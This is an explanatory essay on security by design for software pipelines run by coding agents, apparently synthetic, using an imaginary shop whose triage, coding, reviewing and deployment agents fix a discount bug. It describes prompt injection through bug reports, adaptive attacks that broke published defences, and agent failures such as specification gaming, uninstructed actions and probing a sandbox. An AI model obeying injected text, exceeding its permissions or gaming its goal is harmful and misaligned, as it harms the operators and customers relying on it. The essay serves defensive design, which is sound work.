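# Security by design in software pipelines run by AI agents

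## How agents write, review and deploy software

A coding agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a task and has access to tools such as a command line, files and a code repository. Software teams now use these agents, often several in sequence, to read bug reports, write and review fixes, and deploy them to live machines. In such a pipeline, security by design means deciding before the agents run what each one may access, what it may change and which checks it cannot bypass, so that a deceived or mistaken agent does limited harm.

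Coding agents are already in common use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, of whom 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, though it reweighted the answers to correct for familiarity with its products. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of agents in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as configuration files written for an agent or changes signed by one. It found them in about 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, against 26% of older projects. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so the 72% probably overstates adoption at an organization such as a bank.

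### One change, from bug report to production

A customer of an imaginary online shop, built from standard parts, notices that a discount code takes its ten percent off twice. The customer describes the problem on the shop's public bug tracker, a web page where anyone can file a report.

When people do all the work, an employee first reads the report, checks that the fault is real and passes it to a programmer. Programmers call this triage. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores every file and its history of changes. The programmer copies the code, corrects the discount calculation and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change kept separate from the main code until someone approves and merges it.

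Opening the pull request starts the shop's CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automation that builds, tests and releases code whenever it changes. A runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, fetches the proposed code, builds it and runs the tests. A second programmer reads the change and approves it. After the merge, the automation installs the new version in production, the machines that serve real customers. The whole sequence, from request to running software, is called the pipeline.

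Several of these steps need proof of permission, which programs mostly give with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Any program that obtains a copy can use it. The shop's automation needs one token to fetch private code and a more powerful one to change production. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, everything in a job on the company's Actions automation service shares one trust domain by default, and every process on the machine can read the settings and files that hold tokens. That arrangement suits automation that follows a fixed script, but an agent running on the same machine doesn't follow one.

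### The loop inside a coding agent

A language model alone only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) notes that without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". In a coding agent, a harness carries out the steps instead of the user. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its commands and enforces its limits.

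In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains how the company's agent, Codex, works. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

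Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the most widely used coding agent, gives the example of an agent told to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step after getting the result of the previous one, so the shop cannot list in advance the commands that its discount fix will require.

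A software team can put checks in the harness, because every tool call passes through it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a pause for human approval as options before a tool runs. All of these are conventional code, and they work the same way whatever led the model to make the call.

The harness also changes often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 new releases a week across five open-source harnesses. The study also ran the same model inside 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly double the computation and tool calls. Every concrete regression the study documented had passed the project's automated checks. The study measured quality and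 resource use, not security, but the result matters for security testing too, because a test of an agent covers only one model inside one version of a harness.

Many tools come from outside the harness, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool's provider runs a program called an MCP server, which gives each tool a name, a description and a list of arguments. The harness shows these to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. The sample call in the announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), invokes a tool named "search" with the query "otters"; a call that refunds an order could have the same form. The protocol's maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

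A harness's limits do not automatically apply to outside tools. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

### Why a model cannot tell instructions from data

Before a user's request reaches the model, the harness adds a lot of other text. Codex adds tool descriptions, a description of the sandbox and instructions from several files. Most coding agents look for an instruction file in the repository, commonly called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where a team writes down its conventions. An attacker who can edit the repository can add instructions there too. Claude Code also loads notes that it saved in earlier sessions. Once the agent loop starts, the model also receives source files, error messages, web pages, replies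 from MCP servers and messages from other agents.

The context window, which holds all this, is finite. When it fills up, the harness compresses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A programmer who types "don't touch the payment code" at the start of a long session can't count on the model still having that instruction at the end.

All of this material reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words, not the passwords above). Labels in the sequence, which are themselves only tokens, mark whether each part is supposed to come from the system's operator, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give authority to the user's words and to treat a tool's output only as information.

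This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent obeys text placed in material it reads, such as a bug report or web page, as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Databases once had a problem that looks the same. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with queries that keep the command apart from the data, so that the database never interprets a customer's name as a command. Telephone engineers had made a similar fix, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. In the 1980s they moved control signals to a separate channel from the voices, after which whistling into the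 phone no longer affected the switch.

A language model has no obvious point at which to separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have for SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

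In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that wording can largely override speaker labels inside a model. They put identical passages under different speaker labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. They then tested it on text worded like a user's message but labelled as a tool's output. In one model, this text registered as 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

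Models are getting better at resisting familiar attacks. In the same paper, standard injections against an agent succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model tested but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised known attacks, and they point out that human testers still succeed nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Coding adds a difficulty that better labels would not remove. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, points out that software documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. An agent that refused to act on anything it found in a file would be useless for coding. The survey lists reliably separating trusted instructions from untrusted text in coding work as an open problem.

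### Six levels of autonomy

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do before a person checks its work. Jha and colleagues sort this into six levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves | How far a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
| 1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment in | The adopted fragment |
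| 2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits across it | Each set of edits | The repository, after approval |
| 3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, calls external tools | Individual commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, the build server, connected services |
| 4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | The finished outcome | Shared infrastructure and production |
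| 5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement work unprompted | The policies that govern it, and exceptions | Anything the policies allow |

Security changes at level 3 because the agent can now run commands. A bad command takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a bad edit at level 2 has no effect until somebody accepts it. The machine may hold tokens and other people's code, and rejecting the resulting pull request does not undo what the command did.

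At level 4 the person sees only the outcome. The pull request for the discount fix would show which lines of code changed, but not which web pages the agent had read, which packages it had installed while testing or what it had sent over the network. Any harm done along the way may have reached shared systems before the reviewer opens the pull request.

The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same agent can work at level 2 in the morning and level 4 overnight. Claude Code has a manual mode that requires approval for each edit and command, but current versions normally start interactive sessions in "auto" mode. In auto mode, the user gets few approval requests because a second program, a classifier, screens most of the agent's actions and stops those it classifies as risky. A person can still watch and interrupt, but this mode is most of the way from level 3 to level 4. Claude Code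 can also restore files it has edited, but it cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

Most developers still don't use agents in production. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Their caution seems to be easing, though. In a smaller survey from May, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% the year before.

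### The shop with four agents

Suppose the shop belongs to that 20% and hands the whole path from bug report to production to four agents.

| Agent | What it needs to read | What it needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Public bug reports, the list of known bugs | Label reports, close duplicates, write a task for the coding agent |
| Coding agent | The task, the repository, documentation on the web, test output | Edit a copy of the code, run commands, install packages, open a pull request |
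| Reviewing agent | The pull request, the task, the surrounding code, test results | Comment, then approve the change or send it back |
| Deployment agent | The approved change, CI/CD results, error rates in production | Start the release, watch it, restore the old version if it fails |

The triage agent reads the customer's complaint about the discount, finds no earlier report of the fault, and writes a task to find out why the discount applies twice at checkout. The coding agent reproduces the fault with a test, corrects the calculation and opens a pull request. The reviewing agent compares the change with the task and approves it. The deployment agent releases the new version to production and watches for a rise in checkout errors.

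The four agents need very different access. The triage agent has to read whatever strangers write, but it doesn't need to touch code. The coding agent needs a command line and some access to the web, but no access to live customer data. The reviewing agent can work without changing any files. Only the deployment agent needs a production token, and it doesn't need to read the customer's complaint. However, if all four run on one runner with the default setup, each can reach the others' tokens.

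The customer has no account on any of the shop's internal systems, but the triage agent reads the customer's complaint. It may then copy some of the customer's wording into the task it writes for the coding agent, which can run commands. GitHub sells a real service like this, which runs agents inside a project's CI/CD, where they may read public bug reports and web pages. GitHub's engineers designed the service on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it should not.

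## What security by design means and the case for it

GitHub starts by assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, which is typical of security by design. The usual definition comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies. A product is secure by design if its makers built it in a way that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" getting into devices, data and connected systems. The makers work out the likely threats first and include protections in their plans. CISA also asks for defence in depth, which means that the failure of one safeguard should not compromise the whole system.

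CISA's definition needs two adjustments to fit the online shop with its four agents. The definition addresses manufacturers, and the shop buys its model and harness from other companies. But the shop decides how to connect the agents, which tokens each one gets and what runs on which machine, so it is the manufacturer of its own pipeline. The definition also covers only malicious actors, but an agent can do damage without being attacked, so the shop's design has to limit an agent that makes a mistake as well as one that an attacker has deceived.

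Other approaches would deal differently with a bug report that tricks the triage agent. A team that relies on patching fixes the problem after somebody finds it, which CISA describes as a "vicious cycle of creating and applying fixes". A team that relies on training leaves the problem to the model's developer, who teaches the model to ignore instructions in bug reports. Testing earlier in development, or "shifting left", means sending the agent hostile bug reports before release. Secure defaults are settings that protect the buyer with no effort on the buyer's part, such as having network access switched off when the harness arrives. CISA compares them to the seatbelts that come with every new car.

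A team that practises security by design asks what the triage agent could do if a stranger controlled it completely, and removes every permission the job doesn't need. The team can use all the other approaches too. Security by design overlaps most with shifting left, because *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for any security work done earlier, which would include design. But early testing only helps with the faults it finds, while a design can also limit the damage from faults that nobody has found.

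### Eight principles from 1975

Most of the ideas behind security by design are fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote about computers that many people shared. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agents may make and cancel bookings, but only its boarding agents may also print the passenger list. They observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight principles that tend to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws.

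| Principle | Rule | How the shop could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | The program that checks releases is short enough for a person to read in full |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | The coding agent can contact only the web addresses on a list |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Outside tools face the same checks as the command line |
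| Open design | Don't rely on attackers' ignorance | The shop could publish its rules, though not its tokens |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys, held separately | The coding agent cannot approve its own change |
| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job requires | The triage agent cannot edit code |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise what users share | Each agent has its own runner |
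| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Approval requests are few enough that people read them |

Least privilege, the principle security engineers cite most for agents, is older than the list. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege.

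*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Separation of privilege works like a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. Separation of duties applies the two-key idea to how a team makes and approves changes.

Saltzer and Schroeder were less sure about logs. They discussed recording break-ins as a substitute for preventing them, and noted that a clever attacker can erase the records along with the other traces. They also didn't treat the eight principles as absolute rules. If a design violates one, they wrote, the designers should review that part carefully and either account for the trouble or make sure it is unimportant.

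Government guidance later turned this kind of advice into lists of practices for software companies. The US standards agency, NIST, released version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022, and CISA's guidance of April 2023 refers companies to it. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The draft of version 1.2, by Booth and colleagues, says secure development is meant to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, limit the harm from those that remain, and remove their root causes. Its definition of vulnerabilities includes "incorrect trust assumptions" as well as coding errors. By that definition, a coding agent that trusts every task from the triage agent has a vulnerability even if all its code is correct.

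### The argument for limiting agents in advance

The case for applying all this to agents has four premises.

1. Agents will sometimes act wrongly, because of an attack or an error.
2. No training or filter rules this out.
3. Limits outside the model can bound the harm.
4. Such limits are cheaper or stronger when a team builds them in first.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Prompt injection accounts for the attacks. For errors, *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) is useful. OpenClaw is an assistant that can browse the web, edit files and run tools on its user's computer, and the paper sorts the risks of such agents into four classes. Three of them give an attacker a way in: prompt injection, malicious extensions and ordinary deployment flaws, such as weak authentication. The fourth, "harmful misoperation", needs no attacker. The agent misreads a vague request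 or sees only part of the situation, and then deletes the wrong files or sends a message to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot that misunderstands the same request only gives a poor answer.

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define a similar kind of event, which they call a control incident. It occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

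Neither document measures how often any of this happens. The premise holds even at a low rate, because agents do so much work. If the shop's agents handled 150 tasks a day and went wrong on one in a thousand, the shop would have an incident about once a week.

### Training and filters against a determined attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences with excellent test results and broke every one, fully or substantially. Such results are therefore weak grounds for doubting the second premise. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

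Nasr and colleagues criticised how developers had tested the defences. Most had used a fixed collection of known attacks, or a generic attack program not adapted to the defence. The researchers used adaptive attacks instead. In the automated versions, a program proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to propose better texts. They chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

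Some of the 12 defences deal with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The results below are for defences against prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. Each percentage is the share of test cases in which the attack worked.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
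| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Filtering (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate model looks for injections and blocks them | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the model again with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the design |

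On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But stacking several filters didn't solve the problem, since many successful injections looked like harmless office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

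These tests show what a strong attacker can do, and the shop would usually face weaker attackers. For example, the automated search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, while a stranger who files a bug report sees little more than what happens to the report. The tests also used models available in 2025, so the percentages are not attack rates for today's models.

Newer models resist familiar attacks much better, and standard injections succeeded no more than 2% of the time against all but one of those that Ye and colleagues tested. But low success rates on standard attacks turned out to be misleading in 2025.

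Even a true success rate of 2% would not be very reassuring on a public bug tracker, where an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 150 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who resends the same failed text will usually fail again, but one who learns from each failure could need far fewer than 150 attempts.

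An AI reviewer has a related weakness. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that using one model to check another's code will miss rare flaws, because a large program can run in far too many ways for any checker to explore. A checker that finds nothing may not have reached the flaw, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it also applies to human reviewers and conventional testing tools.

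Nobody has yet demonstrated a training method or filter that a shop could safely treat as its only protection, but this evidence doesn't prove that a reliable defence inside the model is impossible. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can never prove a defence robust, and by the same logic, the failure of twelve defences doesn't prove that every other defence will fail.

Better models reduce the need for outside limits to guard against accidents. The expected damage from accidents depends on how often they happen, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes justifies looser limits on work that is easy to undo, such as labelling bug reports. This reasoning doesn't carry over to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the cases where the model still fails, and they get better models too. Livshits warns that code which withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. As models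 improve, companies will probably also let them do more without supervision, which makes each remaining failure more damaging.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The third premise rests on the limits of prompt injection, which can change what the model decides to do but not what it has access to. If the triage agent has no token for the code repository, it can't change the repository, even if a malicious bug report or an honest mistake leads it to try.

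Complete mediation matters because the limit must cover every route to the thing it protects. A sandbox that covers the command line does not restrict an outside tool that can reach the same database. The limit also has to work, and conventional limits can fail. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in every penetration exercise they knew of, across many systems, users had managed to write programs that got unauthorized access. But an engineer can usually find and repair a hole in a sandbox because it is a particular fault in a particular program, while nobody can point to a line of code that makes a model follow a stranger's instructions.

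Capable agents put more strain on these limits. NIST, NSA and CISA cite the "advanced cyber capabilities" of the newest systems as one reason incidents involving agents need new methods. An agent that is good at finding security holes might find one in its own sandbox. This is another reason to keep the protective part small, since people can check a short program much more thoroughly than a long one.

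Even with perfect limits, an agent can misuse the powers it is given. The coding agent's job is to change code and open pull requests, so it can always open a bad one. It could get the discount calculation wrong or, after a successful injection, add a hidden way into the shop. Its sandbox will not stop either, so the shop needs a separate check on the change before it reaches customers. Outside limits cap the harm an agent can do but don't prevent it, and how low the cap can be set depends on how much power the job requires.

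Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as lessons from experience, not experimental results. The mechanism is logically sound, but the shop can't infer from that how much harm a particular sandbox or permission scheme prevents in practice.

### Is it cheaper to build the limits first?

The points so far don't rule out adding the limits later. The usual argument for adding them early is that late changes cost more. Booth and colleagues say that, in general, the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort and money it needs to reach the same level. CISA says that the necessary investment cannot be "bolted on" later.

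The best-known evidence for this belief is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. A chart in the book shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold on large projects before the software is delivered. A later report on NASA projects listed nine sources for similar figures. Menzies and colleagues found that only one, Boehm's book, used real project data, and that four were made-up examples.

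They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time and more than 47,000 defects. Mistakes in a project's requirements took a median of 13 minutes each to fix in the requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, near the end. Fixing times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. For design mistakes, the medians were 11 and 13 minutes. The only significant increase was far smaller than a hundredfold. Planning mistakes took about three times as long to fix when developers found them while testing individual parts of the program.

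The study covered only projects that used one development method, which emphasises early reviews, and the typical team had six people working for two months. The records also stop before delivery, so they leave out the cost of fixing software that customers already use. For a security flaw, that cost can include replacing stolen tokens and finding out what an intruder did. But the older sources also claimed huge increases before delivery, and Menzies and colleagues found none, so the belief looks wrong as a general law about individual bugs.

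It may still be right about architecture, meaning the basic arrangement of a system's parts. Menzies and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of an aircraft carrier, where bad early design decisions may be too expensive to change, while teams can revise the software for its radar displays much more easily. They had no data on the question, but they cite a study of a million-line missile defence system, in which design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing. This is a modest difference, and it comes from a single project.

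The shop's pipeline has parts of both kinds. All tool calls pass through the harness, so a rule that blocks one dangerous call should be about as easy to add next year as today. Moving the agents onto separate machines would be harder next year, because by then some scripts would probably depend on a file or token that the agents share, and each script that broke would give somebody a reason to ask for an exception. This seems a good reason to separate the agents at the start, but it is a judgement about how organizations behave, not a measurement.

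A better argument for building some limits first, which doesn't depend on the price of changes, is that a limit added after an incident can't contain that incident. If the coding agent has already sent customer records to a stranger, no later change will bring them back. So the fourth premise holds for limits that prevent irreversible harm, and probably for those that shape the whole pipeline. The shop can reasonably leave many smaller rules until it has seen how its agents work.

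### What the limits cost, and what nobody can foresee

Strict limits could remove much of the benefit of using agents. A coding agent is useful because it decides for itself which files to read and which commands to run. If it has to ask permission each time, a programmer might as well do the job. People also find ways around protection that gets in their way, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles. CISA accepts that secure design may increase development costs, but expects it to save money on maintenance and patches in the long run.

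The shop can reduce this drawback by dividing the work carefully. Li and colleagues trace the danger to a combination of four properties: an agent reads untrusted material, acts on its own, accepts extensions, and has access to valuable files and systems. They consider each manageable by itself. The triage agent needs hardly any access, and the deployment agent has no reason to read strangers' text, so strict limits on these two barely reduce their usefulness. The coding agent is harder to limit because it needs both web pages and a command line to do its job, so the shop has to trade some of its usefulness for safety.

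Another objection is that designers can't foresee what an agent will do. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that proving a system prevents all unauthorized use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps, so a software team can't even list in advance the commands that a normal bug fix will need.

A pipeline's designers can list the files, web addresses and tokens that a job requires and block access to everything else. They don't need to foresee an attack to prevent it this way. If a coding agent cannot reach the production machines, no sequence of commands lets it change them directly, even one that nobody has thought of, unless the limit itself has a flaw.

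The list will contain mistakes, but Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that mistakes in a list of permissions are easy to notice. If the shop leaves out a site the coding agent needs, an installation fails and somebody adds the site that afternoon. If the shop instead kept a list of forbidden sites and left one out, everything would seem to work.

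## Threat modelling a pipeline of agents

Before the shop can list what each agent may access, somebody has to write a threat model. It records what the shop wants to protect, from whom, each way harm could occur and what prevents it.

Most teams build a threat model by answering four questions. Shostack (2024) lists them in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by practitioners, the last question is whether the team did a "good enough" job. The softer wording seems right, since no team can think of every threat.

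Teams often answer the first question by drawing a data flow diagram, which Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* mentions as a technique. The shop's diagram would have arrows from the bug tracker to the triage agent, from the triage agent to the coding agent, and so on to production. The arrows that matter most cross a trust boundary, a point where data or authority passes between parties that the shop trusts to different degrees. For each of these arrows, the team asks what could go wrong, then adds a safeguard, drops the feature or accepts the risk in writing.

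Companies often have two other documents that look similar to a threat model. One is the report from a vulnerability scan, which is an automated search of existing code or machines for known faults. The scan would find nothing wrong with a triage agent that copies a stranger's sentence into a task, because no line of code is faulty. The other is a risk register, a manager's list of things that could hurt the business, from fires to lawsuits, usually with a likelihood and a person responsible for each. It might include "AI agent leaks customer data", but an engineer couldn't tell from that entry which permission to remove.

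### Outsiders, compromised components and honest mistakes

Because of prompt injection, a threat model for agents has to treat strangers' text as a possible source of commands wherever an agent with useful permissions will read it. The model also needs to cover failures that involve no attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) in May 2026, is joint guidance from six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers use the term specification gaming for shortcuts like this, which meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose.

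The shop's team should separate three sources of harm, because they call for different safeguards:

- An outsider, such as a stranger who files a bug report, has no access to the shop's systems and has to act through what the agents read. The shop can let fewer agents read strangers' text.
- A compromised component, such as an outside tool that an attacker has taken over, starts with whatever authority the shop gave it. The shop can reduce that authority and check what the component sends back.
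- An agent's own error needs neither hostile text nor a hostile tool, so screening the inputs for attacks does nothing about it.

Limiting permissions helps against all three. One incident can also involve more than one source. For example, once an outsider has deceived the triage agent, the coding agent is dealing with a compromised component.

Jha and colleagues classify threats differently, with four classes of human attacker and one of "compromised agents", which includes both deceived agents and merely unreliable ones. Combining these makes sense for a safeguard that only checks commands. Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source set of instructions and tools for maintaining software projects with agents, has a guard program that checks certain commands before they run. According to its documentation, "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically". But a team planning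 tests should treat deception and unreliability separately, because sending the coding agent hostile bug reports won't show what it does when a colleague vaguely asks it to tidy up a folder.

### Lists of what can go wrong

Several organizations publish lists to help with the second question. STRIDE, a long-established one, sorts threats by the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Meaning | Example in the shop |
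|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A bug report claims to come from the head of engineering |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Text in a report makes the triage agent close a real bug as a duplicate |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | Two agents share an account, so the logs don't show which one approved a change |
| Information disclosure | Revealing something private | The coding agent pastes private code into a public comment |
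| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Thousands of bogus reports use up the triage agent's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | The triage agent gets the coding agent to run a command that it couldn't run itself |

STRIDE is good at finding threats that a team preoccupied with prompt injection would overlook, such as the shared account, but it has no category for prompt injection itself. In Apache Magpie's STRIDE tables, injected text counts as tampering when it changes how an agent classifies a report, as disclosure when it is meant to get private discussion into a reply, and as elevation of privilege when it tells an agent that only handles reports to start changing code.

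Jha and colleagues sort threats by place. They identify five trust boundaries in a system built around a coding agent:

- human–agent, where a developer's wishes or approval pass to the agent
- agent–model, where the harness sends text to the model and gets its output back
- agent–tool, where the agent runs commands and calls outside tools
- local–cloud, where code, data or credentials move between a developer's machine and a cloud service
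- agent–ecosystem, where the agent brings in packages and plugins

Boundaries make it easier to follow an attack through the pipeline. In a prompt injection, hostile text enters at the agent–model boundary and causes harm at the agent–tool boundary. Jha and colleagues warn that agents often cross several boundaries in one task, and each component tends to trust what the previous one passed on, even after an attacker has corrupted it. But none of the five boundaries lies between one agent and another. In the shop, the handover from the triage agent to the coding agent is probably the most dangerous point in the pipeline, so the shop should add a sixth, agent–agent boundary.

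To check for problems that have already happened elsewhere, the shop can use a top ten from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name these risks:

1. hijacking of the agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identity and privilege
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
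6. poisoning of memory and context
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The announcement gives a named case for six of the ten risks. It gives none for communication between agents or for cascading failures, the two most specific to a pipeline like the shop's, so the evidence for those is thinner. The categories also overlap, so a bug report that hijacks the triage agent and leads the coding agent to misuse a token could count under at least three. The list works well as a final check, but the number of entries it produces wouldn't measure how much danger the shop is in.

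NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. This could help the shop describe its attackers precisely. For example, the stranger on the bug tracker can submit any text and watch what happens to the report, but can't see the agents' instructions. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so the shop needs another source for the agents' own errors.

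The Five Eyes guidance covers both attacks and errors. ASD's ACSC and its partners use five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor setup, such as checking a permission only when the agent starts, so that the agent can still use it after circumstances change.
- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts, misread requests and obedience to an attacker.
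- Structural risks come from the connections between parts, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can work out from the scattered logs which one caused it.

The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. By that standard the triage agent is probably acceptable, but an agent that changes a live checkout isn't. The shop could follow the advice by using an ordinary script for releases and having the deployment agent only recommend when to run it.

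The agencies don't say exactly where low risk ends, and they present the advice as a precaution while standards and testing methods mature, not as the result of a measurement. They seem to expect some organizations to go beyond low-risk uses, because the same document recommends human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. Still, not giving the job to an agent is a legitimate response to a threat, though a team that has already bought the agents may be reluctant to consider it.

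### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A small team may want to start with a quicker test of each agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection, which uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route for sending data out.

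Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

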